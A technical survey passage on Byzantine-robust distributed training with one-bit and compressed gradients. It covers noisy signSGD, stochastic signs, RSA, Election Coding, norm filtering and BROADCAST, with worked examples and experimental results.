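Chen and colleagues kept the one-bit messages and the vote. Since the vote follows the median, they measured the damage by the gap between the expected median and the mean of the workers' gradients. They proved that the average gradient size over a long run is at most twice this gap, plus a term for the random variation of the median. They also constructed a problem in which the gradient size never falls below the gap, so a better proof could not remove the gap from the bound. Training with the coordinate-wise median of full-precision gradients fails on the same problem, so the failure there comes from the median, and sending more bits would not help.

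Their remedy is to add random noise to each gradient before taking its sign, as Chen and Wang later did on a single worker. If the noise is symmetric, with a single peak and standard deviation s, then a gradient g that is small compared with s comes out positive with probability roughly ½ + c · g/s, for some constant c. Because this probability is linear in g, a gradient of −10 shifts it ten times as far as a gradient of +1, and the expected votes add up to a multiple of the sum of the gradients. The table shows the effect of normal noise on the workers with gradients +1, +1 and −10.

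| Standard deviation of the added noise | Probability that the vote is correct (negative) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 29% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 63% |
| 100 | 52% |

If there is too little noise, the two small gradients still decide the vote, and if there is too much, the vote is close to a coin toss. Chen and colleagues proved that the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/s, where s is the noise scale, so the noise must grow with the length of the run to remove the gap completely. They set s to (Td)^¼, and the squared gradient then falls like d^¾/T^¼, compared with √(d/T) for SGD.

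In their experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, each worker held data for only one or two digits. SignSGD with exact gradients got stuck at poor accuracy. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 or 0.00001 helped, and so did replacing the full dataset with random batches of 128 examples, which introduce noise of their own. So although larger batches correct for skewed noise, smaller ones can reduce the harm from unequal data.

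Noise also reduces robustness. Chen and colleagues pointed out that it gradually turns the median into a mean, which should give Byzantine workers more influence. They thought some noise could still be worthwhile when there are few attackers and the data is very uneven, but left the size of the trade-off to later work.

### Stochastic signs and their tolerance limit

Jin, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic-Sign SGD for Federated Learning with Theoretical Guarantees*, calculated this trade-off for a closely related method. A worker with gradient g sends +1 with probability (b + g)/(2b) and −1 otherwise, where b is at least as large as any honest worker's |g|. This is equivalent to adding noise drawn uniformly from the interval between −b and b before taking the sign. The expected message is

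(b + g)/(2b) − (b − g)/(2b) = g/b

The expected total of the honest votes is therefore the sum of the honest gradients divided by b, which always has the same sign as the average honest gradient. For the workers with gradients +1, +1 and −10, and b = 10, the expected total is −0.8 and the vote is correct about 70% of the time.

The same calculation gives the number of attackers the vote can tolerate. Jin and colleagues assume that attackers know the true gradient and always send the opposite sign. Each one moves the total by a full vote in the wrong direction, while an honest worker contributes only g/b on average. The expected total keeps the correct sign only if

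f < |Σ gᵢ| / b

where the sum runs over the honest workers. Suppose 100 honest workers have an average gradient of 0.01 and b = 0.1. Their gradients sum to 1, so the limit is 1/0.1 = 10 attackers. If all honest gradients are equal, the vote is right about 69% of the time with five attackers and is no better than a coin toss with ten. Ten attackers among 110 workers are about 9%, far below the 50% that the vote tolerates when attackers are blind.

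Each coordinate has its own limit on the number of attackers, and the lowest one applies. The limit is highest when all honest gradients are equal and b is exactly their size. Every honest worker then votes correctly, so 100 of them can outvote 99 attackers. If workers have different data, their gradients partly cancel and the limit drops. It approaches zero near a solution, where the honest gradients sum to almost zero but b can't shrink with the sum because the individual gradients don't vanish.

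The choice of b also affects convergence. With a moderate b, Jin and colleagues could prove convergence only up to a residual error, which shrinks as the number of workers grows. They removed this error by setting b to (Td)^¼, like the noise of Chen and colleagues. For a model with 11 million parameters and 100,000 rounds, that makes b about 1,000. In the example with 100 workers, this lowers the limit from 10 attackers to 0.001, so the setting that guarantees convergence without attackers can't withstand even one.

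The smallest permitted b is the largest honest |g|, which changes with every round and coordinate and nobody knows in advance. If workers reported their largest values, an attacker could report an enormous one. Jin and colleagues tested both fixed values of b and this ideal one. The table gives their MNIST test accuracies for the ideal b, with 31 honest workers that each hold examples of two or four digits.

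| Attackers | signSGD, 2 digits | Stochastic signs, 2 digits | signSGD, 4 digits | Stochastic signs, 4 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 92.3% | 90.5% | 93.1% |
| 2 | 60.2% | 92.7% | 87.3% | 93.4% |
| 4 | 47.4% | 84.5% | 81.5% | 92.3% |

Stochastic signs help most when the data are most uneven. However, these figures are favourable because they use the ideal b, which no real system would have. In the tests with fixed values of b, accuracy fell faster under attack when b was larger, as expected from the limit.

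Because the limit is highest early in training, Jin and colleagues added a reputation system. Each worker starts with a credit of 1. After every round, the server raises the credit by the fraction of coordinates in which the worker agreed with the vote and lowers it by the fraction in which it disagreed. Votes count in proportion to credit, and workers with negative credit have no vote. On CIFAR-10, five attackers made training diverge without the credits, but with the credits, accuracy was almost the same as without an attack. The attackers in this test voted wrongly from the first round. Others could vote honestly to build up credit before attacking, and an honest worker with unusual data could lose its vote.

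They also tried error feedback on the server alone. The server stores the part of the average vote that its one-bit reply leaves out and adds it to the next round's average. The workers still send only signs, so their influence is still capped. With bounded gradients and no attackers, the method converges without a residual error. With three attackers on CIFAR-10, though, it did worse than the plain vote, probably because the stored error carried wrong votes into later rounds.

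### RSA: signs of model differences

Li, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *RSA*, apply the sign to models instead of gradients. In their method, Byzantine-robust stochastic aggregation, each worker i trains its own model θᵢ and the server keeps another, θ₀. A penalty of weight λ holds them together:

minimise Σ [ℒᵢ(θᵢ) + λ‖θᵢ − θ₀‖₁] over the honest workers

Leaving aside an optional regularisation term, the updates are

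θᵢ ← θᵢ − γ(gᵢ + λ · sign(θᵢ − θ₀)) at worker i

θ₀ ← θ₀ − γλ · Σ sign(θ₀ − θᵢ) at the server

The server's sum also includes the Byzantine workers' terms, but each worker can move a coordinate of θ₀ by at most γλ per round, no matter how extreme a model it sends.

Gradient sizes still matter, although the server uses only signs. If a worker's gradient g is smaller than λ, the penalty keeps its model oscillating around θ₀. The model spends more time on the side towards which the gradient pushes it, so over many rounds the average sign of its difference from θ₀ is proportional to g/λ. The penalty weight plays the same role as b in stochastic signs.

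For the three workers with targets 1, 2 and 10, θ₀ settles at the median, 2, if λ = 1 and at 3 if λ = 3. It reaches the mean, 4.33, once λ is at least 5.67, the size of the largest gradient at that point. Li and colleagues prove that, in general, if λ is at least as large as every coordinate of every honest gradient at the correct solution, the penalised problem has the same solution as the original.

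A large λ also strengthens attackers. They always pull with full force, so f of them can hold the server at a point where the honest gradients still sum to fλ. The convergence theorem has the matching form

E‖error‖² ≤ C₁/T + C₂λ²f²

after T rounds, where C₁ and C₂ are constants. The residual error grows with the square of the number of attackers. It also grows with data heterogeneity, because more uneven data require a larger λ. A smaller λ reduces the attackers' influence but moves the solution towards the median, and Li and colleagues recommend a value slightly below the threshold. Their theorem needs no estimate of f, but it assumes strongly convex losses, which excludes neural networks.

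Li and colleagues tested RSA on MNIST with a linear classifier and 20 workers, two for each digit. The attackers all copied the same honest worker's message, so with eight attackers, half of all messages represented a single digit. The median, the geometric median and Krum all failed, while RSA came close to 60% accuracy, roughly the best possible with the data for four digits missing. However, they chose different values of λ for different attacks, from 0.01 to 0.5, and a real operator would have to choose one without knowing the attack.

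RSA was designed as a defence, and its workers send their full models. The server uses only the sign of each difference, so a worker that already knows θ₀ could send only that sign and save 31 of every 32 bits.

### One-bit methods in 2025 and 2026

*One-Bit Model Aggregation for Differentially Private and Byzantine-Robust Personalized Federated Learning* (Lan, Xiao and Zhang, 2025) still describes robust one-bit training on heterogeneous data as relatively unexplored. In its method, PRoBit+, workers send stochastic signs of the change in their models, and the server estimates the average change instead of holding a vote. The maximum-likelihood estimate is b times the average of the signs, so one of n workers can shift it by at most 2b/n. In the example with 100 honest workers and b = 0.1, ten attackers still cancel the whole signal. But near that limit the estimate is close to zero, so a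 wrong step is small, whereas a vote takes a full step even when the result is narrow.

PRoBit+ also adjusts b during training. Without attackers, it was about as accurate as full-precision averaging on small images of clothing and on CIFAR-10. It did better than earlier one-bit methods under several attacks.

Voting on stochastic signs is also slow. Jiang and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on momentum, give the rate that Jin and colleagues proved as d^⅜/T^⅛. At that rate, halving the gradient takes 256 times as many rounds. Jiang, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Revisiting Distributed Sign-Based Variance Reduction*, showed that with a fixed b the vote may never reach a solution, even if every worker knows its exact gradient.

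One counterexample has three workers whose expected messages at the solution are u, u and −2u, which sum to zero. The server moves by the sign of the total, which for three votes q₁, q₂ and q₃ equals (q₁ + q₂ + q₃ − q₁q₂q₃)/2. The expected value of this sign is u³, so the vote keeps pushing the model away from the solution. For u = 1/16, the average gradient stays above 1/1542 however long training runs. This error is small, but it shows that the vote can be biased even when the messages are unbiased.

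To avoid this bias, Jiang and colleagues have the server keep a running estimate of the average gradient. Workers send compressed corrections to this estimate, and the server takes the sign only when it replies. The gradient then shrinks like 1/T^⅓, where T is the number of rounds, so halving it takes eight times as many rounds.

They did not consider attackers, and the design loses the vote's protection because the corrections carry magnitudes and a Byzantine worker can send one of any size. The server also multiplies its old estimate by 1 − β in each round, so a false correction fades slowly when β is small. With β = 0.01, more than a third of it remains after 100 rounds.

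## 2019 and 2020: duplicating computation to protect the vote

Adding noise or magnitudes to the signs corrects some of the vote's errors but usually gives attackers more influence. *Election Coding for Distributed Learning* (Sohn, Han and colleagues, 2020) keeps the plain one-bit vote and uses extra computation instead. Several workers process the same data, so fewer honest workers vote wrongly by chance and add to the attackers' votes.

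The idea of duplicating work came from training with full-precision gradients. To tolerate f attackers, *DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) has groups of 2f + 1 workers compute the same sum of gradients. The honest members of a group send identical vectors, so a vote within the group returns the exact sum even if all the attackers belong to it, and the final model is the same as if there had been no attackers. Chen, Wang and colleagues proved that no scheme can guarantee the exact sum with fewer than 2f + 1 copies of each gradient, so tolerating five attackers means computing each gradient 11 times. *DETOX* (Rajput, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses smaller groups and passes the results of the group votes to a robust aggregation rule, since attackers may hold a majority in some groups.

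### Five partitions and five workers

In Election Coding, the operator splits the training data into n partitions for n workers and gives each worker one or more of them. In every round, a worker computes a gradient for each of its partitions. For each coordinate, it takes the majority of the gradients' signs and sends the result as one bit. The server then takes the majority of the n bits for that coordinate. This is meant to recover the majority opinion, which is the sign that most of the n partition gradients would have if all were computed honestly.

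The redundancy r is the average number of partitions per worker, and it equals 1 for the plain vote. The smallest example in the paper has five workers and r = 3.8. Suppose partitions D1 and D2 give a minus sign for some coordinate and the other three give a plus sign.

| Worker | Partitions | Their signs | Bit sent if honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D1 | − | − |
| 2 | D2, D3, D4 | − + + | + |
| 3, 4 and 5 | all five | − − + + + | + |

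In a plain vote, plus would win by three to two, and one Byzantine worker could reverse the result. With this assignment, plus wins by four to one, so one Byzantine worker can only reduce the lead to three to two.

The same holds for any combination of signs. Workers 3, 4 and 5 process all five partitions, so their honest votes always match the majority sign. Worker 1 is wrong only if D1 has the minority sign, and worker 2 only if at least two of its three partitions do. They can't both be wrong, because that would take three minority signs and five partitions have at most two. At most one honest vote is therefore wrong, and one Byzantine worker raises the total to at most two wrong votes out of five.

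If each partition's sign is correct 54% of the time, the majority sign across five partitions is correct 57.5% of the time. In a plain vote, one worker that inverts its estimate lowers this to 54.5%, and one that knows the true gradient and always votes against its sign lowers it to 37.5%, worse than a coin toss. The assignment in the table keeps the accuracy at 57.5% in both cases.

Overlap alone does not protect the vote. Sohn and colleagues illustrate their general framework with another assignment, in which the five workers hold, in order, D1; D2; D1, D3 and D5; D2, D4 and D5; and D1, D3 and D4. If D1 and D3 have the minority sign, workers 1, 3 and 5 all vote wrongly, and the server gets the wrong result even though no worker lied. In the reviews that NeurIPS (2020) published with the paper, one reviewer pointed out that this assignment cannot withstand an attacker.

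### Deterministic codes and perfect tolerance

Sohn and colleagues call an assignment perfectly tolerant of f attackers if the server always recovers the majority opinion, whatever those f workers send. For an odd number of workers, each with an odd number of partitions, they proved that this holds exactly when the assignment meets one condition:

*However ⌊n/2⌋ of the partitions come to hold the minority sign, at most ⌊n/2⌋ − f workers get a wrong local majority.*

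Here ⌊n/2⌋ is n/2 rounded down, the largest possible minority. Adding f lies to the ⌊n/2⌋ − f honest errors gives ⌊n/2⌋ wrong votes, one too few to win. Smaller minorities need no separate check, because removing minority signs can only reduce the number of errors.

Their deterministic code meets the condition for any f of at least 1 and below ⌊n/2⌋. It uses three kinds of worker:

- (n − 1)/2 − f workers each process one partition, all different.
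- A few workers each process a block of 2f + 1 of the remaining partitions. Neighbouring blocks share f partitions.
- All other workers process every partition.

To mislead a worker with a block, at least f + 1 of its partitions must have the minority sign. Because neighbouring blocks overlap, misleading k such workers takes at least f + k minority signs. Each of those signs could instead have misled one single-partition worker, so an adversary never gains enough by concentrating them on the blocks. The resulting redundancy is

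r = (n + 2f + 1)/2 − (⌊(n − 2f − 1)/(2f + 2)⌋ + ½) · (n − 2f − 1)/n

With f = ⌊n/2⌋, the largest possible number of attackers, perfect tolerance requires every worker to process everything, so r = n.

| Workers | Attackers | Redundancy of the deterministic code | 2f + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 3.8 | 3 |
| 7 | 2 | 5.9 | 5 |
| 15 | 3 | 10.2 | 7 |
| 49 | 5 | 27.3 | 11 |
| 101 | 1 | 28.2 | 3 |
| 101 | 10 | 58.2 | 21 |

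One reviewer objected that even a single attacker requires a redundancy of about n/4 when there are many workers. A simpler scheme needs less redundancy. The deterministic code always includes at least 2f + 1 workers that process every partition, and a vote among 2f + 1 of them is enough to defeat f attackers. If the server used only those 2f + 1 workers, it would get the same result with r = 2f + 1, the figure in the last column. Rounds would take no longer, since either way the server waits for the workers that process every partition.

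In a 2019 version of the paper, Sohn and colleagues proved that their code has the lowest possible redundancy for five and seven workers. But the proof assumes the server takes a simple majority of all n votes, so it doesn't cover a server that ignores some workers.

Perfect tolerance also means recovering the majority vote, not the sign of the true gradient. With gradients of +1, +1 and −10, for example, the code recovers a positive sign, although the average gradient is negative. To converge, the method therefore needs the same noise assumptions and large batches as signSGD with majority vote does without attackers.

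### Random Bernoulli codes

The other construction, a random Bernoulli code, saves computation but doesn't protect the vote with certainty. Each worker receives each partition with probability q, independently of all other assignments, so the expected redundancy is nq. The operator can choose any q without knowing the number of attackers.

The server's vote now depends on u, the probability that an honest worker's local majority matches the sign of the true gradient. If every attacker sends the wrong sign, the correct sign wins on average as long as (1 − φ)u is above one half. Local voting raises u, so the vote can tolerate a larger fraction of attackers. The table gives the values for partitions whose signs are correct 54% of the time.

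| Partitions per worker | u | Tolerable fraction of attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 7% |
| 5 | 57% | 13% |
| 25 | 66% | 24% |
| 101 | 79% | 37% |

Sohn and colleagues proved that if q is at least 2√(C log(n)/n), for some constant C > 0, then u approaches 1 as the number of workers grows. In the limit, the vote withstands any fraction of attackers below one half, even if they know the true gradient. With C = 1, the redundancy is 24 for 40 workers and 166 for 1,000. Each worker's share of the data falls from 61% to 17%, but total computation still rises.

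The guarantee is weak when gradients are noisy. In the paper's example, a fifth of the workers are attackers, each batch has 128 examples, and the gradient is as large as the noise of a single example. The bound on the chance of a wrong vote is then below 1% for 40 or more workers. But one batch in this example has a signal-to-noise ratio S of √128, or about 11, far above the values Bernstein and colleagues measured late in training. At S = 0.1 and C = 1, the bound is useful only with well over 100,000 workers.

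The convergence theorem has a related gap. To show that the average gradient shrinks like 1/√T over T rounds, it assumes that the bound on wrong votes holds in every coordinate throughout training. For a fixed number of workers and a fixed batch size, the bound can't keep holding as the gradient approaches zero, because S also approaches zero. The proof also assumes that honest workers vote independently, although workers with the same partitions tend to make the same mistakes.

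Random assignment also distributes the work unevenly when redundancy is low. With 15 workers and an average of two partitions each, a worker has a 12% probability of receiving no data at all. An attacker who knows the assignment could corrupt the workers with the most partitions and leave the least accurate ones honest. In *ByzShield*, Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy (2020) studied attackers who use this knowledge to corrupt the most damaging workers. They derived their assignments from expander graphs, which limit how many gradients any small set of workers can control.

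### Tests on image classifiers

Sohn and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 5, 9 or 15 rented cloud machines and averaged each result over three runs. All methods used Signum, and the attackers inverted their signs. The table gives the minutes of training needed to reach a given test accuracy. The lower and higher redundancies are 2.5 and 3.8 for five workers, and 2 and 3 for nine.

| Workers | Attackers | Target accuracy | Plain vote | Lower redundancy | Higher redundancy |
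|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 85% | 191 | 119 | 137 |
| 5 | 1 | 89% | never | 287 | 392 |
| 5 | 2 | 79% | never | 56 | 59 |
| 5 | 2 | 88% | never | 245 | 245 |
| 9 | 2 | 85% | 208 | 137 | 149 |
| 9 | 2 | 89% | 382 | 334 | 351 |
| 9 | 3 | 79% | 750 | 352 | 123 |
| 9 | 3 | 88% | never | 609 | 394 |

Redundancy saved time in every case, although each round took longer. For five workers, the paper's times are all close to multiples of 4.8 minutes for the plain vote and 9.8 minutes at r = 3.8, presumably the time per epoch. If so, 3.8 times the computation only about doubled the time per epoch, and the run with one attacker reached 85% in 14 epochs instead of 40. Redundancy would probably save less time on a system that spends most of its time computing gradients.

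When attackers were few, the codes were typically 5 to 10 percentage points more accurate than the plain vote and nearly matched a run without attackers. With larger minorities of attackers, such as 6 of 15 workers, the codes were 15 to 30 points more accurate than the plain vote at the end of training. The deterministic code for five workers is guaranteed to tolerate only one attacker, but with two it still beat the plain vote by more than 20 points.

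Extra computation doesn't explain all of this gain. When Sohn and colleagues halved the batch size per partition, so that workers did only 1.25 or 1.5 times as much computation as in the plain vote, the Bernoulli codes were still 20 to 30 points more accurate. This is likely because workers with shared data also share sampling errors, so their honest votes agree more often and fewer of them match the attackers' votes by chance.

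With 15 workers, a Bernoulli code using 1.5 times the computation also did better than the coordinate-wise median of full-precision gradients, whose messages are 32 times longer. The codes kept their advantage with ResNet-50 and when the researchers added random noise to every partition's gradient.

Another experiment used a linear classifier to predict whether Amazon employees should get access to a resource. The attackers voted +1 in every coordinate, a fault that the blind-attacker model of Bernstein and colleagues excludes. With 5 attackers among 15 or 49 workers, a Bernoulli code with r = 2 reached acceptable accuracy much sooner than the plain vote.

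None of these attackers used knowledge of the true gradient. This matters little for the deterministic codes, because their theorem holds whatever the attackers send, as long as the number of attackers stays within the design limit. The Bernoulli codes, however, ran at redundancies of 2 to 3, while the theorem with C = 1 would require about 13 for 15 workers. Neither theory nor experiment therefore supports their resistance to colluding attackers at such low redundancy.

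### Control over the data

Election Coding keeps messages at one bit per coordinate in both directions, regardless of the level of redundancy. Distributing several copies of the training data adds some traffic. The main overhead is computation, which for the deterministic codes grows in proportion to the number of workers when the fraction of attackers is fixed.

Sohn and colleagues assume that the workers are trustworthy and that attackers only alter messages on the way to the server. Two reviewers thought this attack model too weak. The deterministic guarantee still extends to malicious workers, since a worker affects the others only through the one bit it sends, and the proof allows that bit to be anything. Corrupted data is a more serious problem. If a partition has wrong labels, every honest worker that holds it computes a misleading sign, and the code protects a majority vote that already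 includes that sign.

The operator must also decide which worker processes which data. This is feasible in a data centre, where one organisation owns the machines and the dataset, but not in federated learning, where hospitals and phone users would have to give copies of their records to other participants, some of whom may be hostile. *One-Bit Byzantine-Tolerant Distributed Learning via Over-the-Air Computation* (2023) therefore applies Bernoulli coding and two-level voting to wireless data centres, where the workers' radio signals add up in the air to form the server's count.

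Heavy computation also remains an obstacle for related methods that use full gradients. According to *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks* (2025), schemes that recover the exact gradient still need very high redundancy, which strains the participating devices' processors and storage.

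## 2019 to 2021: compressed gradients meet robust aggregation rules

Sending only the signs of gradients limits each worker's influence but discards magnitudes. From 2019, several groups had workers send compressed gradients that keep magnitudes, which the server combined using a rule meant to resist attackers. A Byzantine worker can then send values of any size again, and the server has to distinguish these from honest messages that contain compression noise.

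### Dropping the longest messages

*Communication-Efficient and Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Error Feedback* (Ghosh, Maity and colleagues, 2019) proposed a simple rule called norm filtering. The server sorts the compressed gradients by length, drops the longest share τ of them, and averages the rest. This requires an estimate of the attackers' share of the workers, φ, because τ must be at least φ. If a Byzantine gradient survives the filter, the server must have dropped at least one honest gradient that was at least as long, so an attacker can't ruin the average by sending an enormous gradient.

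The server has to measure each vector's length itself, because an attacker could report a small length for a huge vector. Ghosh and colleagues also analyse a milder case in which attackers can choose any input but a trusted component compresses it and reports its length.

Their theory assumes that all data come from the same distribution and that each worker computes an exact gradient over its m examples. The Byzantine workers may collude and send anything. After T rounds, the smallest squared gradient is at most a term that shrinks like 1/T plus a residual error of order

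d² · [φ²/m + (1 − α)/m + 1/(nm)]

where α is the contraction constant of the compressor. The gradient here is that of the expected loss on new data, so some error remains even without attackers. With no compression, α = 1 and the middle term disappears. The result then matches the rate that Yin and colleagues proved for the median and trimmed mean. For fixed d, no algorithm can improve on its dependence on φ, m and n.

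Compression and attackers limit each other in the proof. In the milder case, and leaving noise aside, the error of the server's average relative to the true gradient is at most

(√(1 − α) + 2φ) / (1 − τ)

The first term comes from compression and the second from the attackers. If the ratio is below 1, the step still lowers the loss. The table shows the stricter condition for unrestricted attackers, assuming the server drops exactly as many messages as there are attackers. For TopK, α = K/d, so each value is also the share of coordinates that workers must send.

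| Byzantine fraction φ | Smallest α for which the theorem holds | Smallest α at which compression leaves the order of the error unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.9999 |
| 5% | 0.36 | 0.9975 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| 15% | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 20% | none | none |

If workers send a tenth of their coordinates, the theorem covers only about one attacker in 80 workers. These values are worst cases, since TopK loses less when a few coordinates dominate the gradient. Ghosh and colleagues point out that α is often fairly high in neural network training.

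In a second version, workers use error feedback. The theorem then holds for up to about 10% attackers however strong the compression, but its residual error contains the term

[φ² + τ² + (τ − φ)²] · (1 − α)/α · G²

multiplied by a constant, where G² bounds the squared gradient of every honest worker. With no attackers and τ = 0 the term vanishes, in line with the earlier result that error feedback makes compression nearly free. With 10% attackers and α = 0.01, the full term is more than 100 times G². That guarantee is empty, because the squared gradient can't exceed G² anyway.

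Most of the experiments used scaled signs, with 200 workers. On a regression problem with 1,000 parameters and 10 or 20 attackers, norm filtering converged better than both plain averaging and signSGD with majority vote. On MNIST, it matched the trimmed mean of uncompressed gradients. Error feedback sped up convergence further. Uncompressed training needed at least 15 times as many bits as training with QSGD to reach a fixed precision on the regression problem. In some tests, the method kept working with up to 40% attackers, far beyond the theorem's limit, but it failed at 50%. It performed poorly when 40 workers were Byzantine and the server dropped only 30 messages.

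In another test, TopK kept 100 of the 1,000 coordinates, and norm filtering beat the trimmed mean. This is probably because most workers send zero for any given coordinate, so the trimmed mean discards many of the few nonzero values as extremes.

### Attackers of ordinary length

Most of these attacks were easy to detect by length. The attackers usually added Gaussian noise with variance 10 to every coordinate, which gives a noise vector of length about 100 when there are 1,000 coordinates. Ghosh and colleagues also tried wrong labels and reversed gradients, but they did not test an attack designed to exploit the noise in honest messages. Gorbunov and colleagues objected that Byzantine workers can use the attack from *A Little Is Enough* to hide in this noise.

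For example, suppose the true gradient has length 1 and each of 90 honest workers adds random noise of length 10, so their messages are about 10 long. Ten attackers send vectors of length 9.5 that point exactly opposite the true gradient. The server drops the ten longest messages, all from honest workers. The noise in the other 80 honest messages mostly cancels, so they add about 80 along the true gradient, while the attackers subtract 10 × 9.5 = 95. The average has a component of (80 − 95)/90 ≈ −0.17 along the true gradient, so the step raises the loss.

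This is consistent with the theorem, whose residual error allows for such noise. But the error bound also grows with d², and the MNIST network had about 795,000 parameters. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence on d may not be optimal and attribute it to filtering by length.

Compression can make it easier for an attacker to hide. RandK that keeps a tenth of the coordinates multiplies the expected squared length of a message by 1 + ω = 10, so honest messages become about 3.2 times as long for the same gradient. An attacker can then send a longer vector without standing out.

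Data and Diggavi (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient SGD in High Dimensions on Heterogeneous Data*, also argued that filtering gradients by length isn't enough when there are many parameters. They instead used a more elaborate outlier filter from robust statistics, which tolerates up to a quarter of the workers being Byzantine and allows each worker to have different data. Each worker sends K random coordinates of its gradient. If K is at least the number of honest workers and attackers make up a constant fraction of all workers, the convergence rate and residual error have the same order as without compression. Error feedback can't improve that order, although it can in training without attackers.

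### How compression noise becomes residual error

In *BROADCAST*, Zhu and Ling analyze a server that takes the geometric median of compressed gradients. They assume an unbiased compressor and a loss whose curvature lies between μ > 0 and L, a condition that excludes neural networks. They compare the method with averaging in the absence of attackers. Let ζ² bound the data heterogeneity, σ² the sampling noise of each worker's gradient, and D² the expected squared length of that gradient. The table gives the learning rate each theorem permits and the squared distance from the best parameters that remains after a long run at a constant learning rate. It omits a small term for inexact computation of the median.

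| Aggregation | Largest learning rate | Residual error |
|---|---|---|
| Average, no attackers | 2/((μ + L)(1 + ω)) | (ζ² + σ²)/(μL) |
| Geometric median, fewer than half Byzantine | μ/(2L²) | (4C²/μ²) · (ζ² + σ² + ωD²) |

Here C = (2 − 2φ)/(1 − 2φ). Under averaging, ω affects only the learning rate. If workers send a tenth of their coordinates, the learning rate must be ten times smaller, but training ends just as close to the solution. Under the geometric median, ω adds to the residual error.

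The difference comes from how errors build up over the rounds. The average of unbiased messages is correct in expectation, and its noise points in a different direction each time. With learning rate γ, each round reduces the expected squared distance from the solution by an amount proportional to γ, while noise adds back an amount proportional to γ². A smaller learning rate therefore reduces the effect of noise relative to progress, and a rate that falls over time removes it completely. But a robust rule can be wrong in the same direction every round. Its error then adds up in proportion to γ, as progress does, so smaller steps don't help.

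This bias exists even without attackers. Suppose 30 honest workers all have the gradient (4, 1, 1), and each sends one coordinate multiplied by 3. If ten workers pick each coordinate, the server receives ten copies each of (12, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3). The compressor is unbiased, and the average of these messages is exactly (4, 1, 1). A server that uses the geometric median instead gets about (1.2, 1.35, 1.35), because the rule treats the ten messages with the large coordinate as outliers.

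The residual term accordingly doesn't vanish at φ = 0, where C = 2 and C² = 4. For exact medians, C² is the same quantity as the bound on κ for the geometric median, written in terms of φ. The proof uses it in the same way. The squared distance of a compressed message from the honest average splits into three parts, from data heterogeneity, sampling and compression, and the last part is at most ω times the squared length of the gradient. Compression thus increases the honest spread, and the rule multiplies the spread by C². (The 4C² in the table includes one factor of 2 for an approximate median and another from the convergence proof.)

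In Zhu and Ling's main experiments, 50 workers are honest and 20 are Byzantine, and each worker sends 10% of its coordinates. This gives

φ = 20/70 ≈ 0.286, C = 10/3, C² ≈ 11.1 and ω = 9

so C²ω = 100 and the compression term in the table is 400D²/μ². Close to the solution, the average squared gradient of an honest worker consists only of heterogeneity and sampling noise. Even with the smallest possible D², compression therefore raises the bound about tenfold.

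Both theorems give upper bounds, which can be loose. In the example with the gradient (4, 1, 1), the honest spread is 36, so the bound on the squared error of an exact median is 4 × 36 = 144, but the actual squared error is about 8. The second theorem also assumes a fixed bound D² on the gradients. Gorbunov and colleagues note that this contradicts strong convexity, under which gradients grow without limit far from the solution. The assumption can hold only if training stays within a limited region. The bias in the example remains despite these two limitations.

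If all 30 workers had sent the same coordinate, their messages would have been identical and the median would have been exact. Later research, including work by Gupta and colleagues, builds on such shared choices.

### Compressing differences instead of gradients

Zhu and Ling's own method, also called BROADCAST, reduces two kinds of noise before the server takes the geometric median. The variance-reduction method SAGA removes the sampling noise, and gradient-difference compression removes the compression noise. Each worker i stores the latest gradient of every one of its m examples. The worker and the server also both hold a reference vector hᵢ. One round has five steps:

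1. The worker picks an example at random, computes its gradient, subtracts the stored gradient of that example and adds the average of all stored gradients. The result is gᵢ.
2. It replaces the stored gradient of that example with the new one.
3. It sends the compressed difference Q(gᵢ − hᵢ).
4. The server reconstructs ĝᵢ = hᵢ + Q(gᵢ − hᵢ) for every worker, takes the geometric median of these vectors and updates the model.
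5. Worker and server both replace hᵢ by hᵢ + ηQ(gᵢ − hᵢ).

As the model converges, the stored gradients approach the current ones, so the corrections in step 1 cancel the sampling noise. The compression noise is at most ω‖gᵢ − hᵢ‖² instead of ω‖gᵢ‖². This matters when workers have different data, because their individual gradients sum to zero at the solution but stay large. Each reference vector hᵢ can approach its worker's gradient gᵢ, so the new bound can still shrink.

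For RandK, the largest permitted η is 1/(1 + ω) = K/d. With this η, the reference vector holds the value the worker last sent for each coordinate. In the example with gradient (4, 1, 1), every hᵢ equals (4, 1, 1) once each worker has sent all three coordinates. All differences are then zero, so the reconstructed vectors agree and any robust rule returns the correct gradient.

Using SAGA alone isn't enough. Zhu and Ling proved that with directly compressed gradients it removes σ² from the residual error but leaves a term proportional to C²ωD². BROADCAST removes that term too, and its theorem needs no bound on the gradients. The residual error is about

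8.2 · (1 + 6ω) · C²ζ²/μ²

apart from the inexact median. Only data heterogeneity remains, so if all honest workers had the same exact gradients, the error would vanish.

Both parts take memory. For ResNet-18, the server would hold 44 MB for each worker, or about 3 GB for 70 workers. SAGA needs much more, since a worker with 1,000 images would store 1,000 gradients, or 44 GB. SAGA needs less memory for linear models, because one number per example is enough to reconstruct its gradient.

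### A guarantee for almost no compression

Zhu and Ling conclude that BROADCAST achieves compression "for free", because its residual error has the same order as that of the uncompressed method. But the theorem requires

ωC² ≤ μ²/(56L²)

Since μ can't exceed L and C² is at least 4, ω can be at most 1/224, about 0.0045. A worker using RandK would have to send more than 99.5% of its coordinates, even with no attackers and the easiest possible loss. For a loss with L = 1,000μ, ω must be below 5 × 10⁻⁹, so a worker with 11 million coordinates would have to send all of them. Gorbunov and colleagues, who pointed out this problem, later proved a result without this restriction for a related method.

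The condition comes from the remaining compression noise. Away from the solution, the differences between gradients and reference vectors can be as large as L times the distance to the solution, and the robust rule amplifies the noise from compressing them by C². If ωC² is too large, the proof can't rule out that this noise moves the model away from the solution as fast as the gradient moves it closer.

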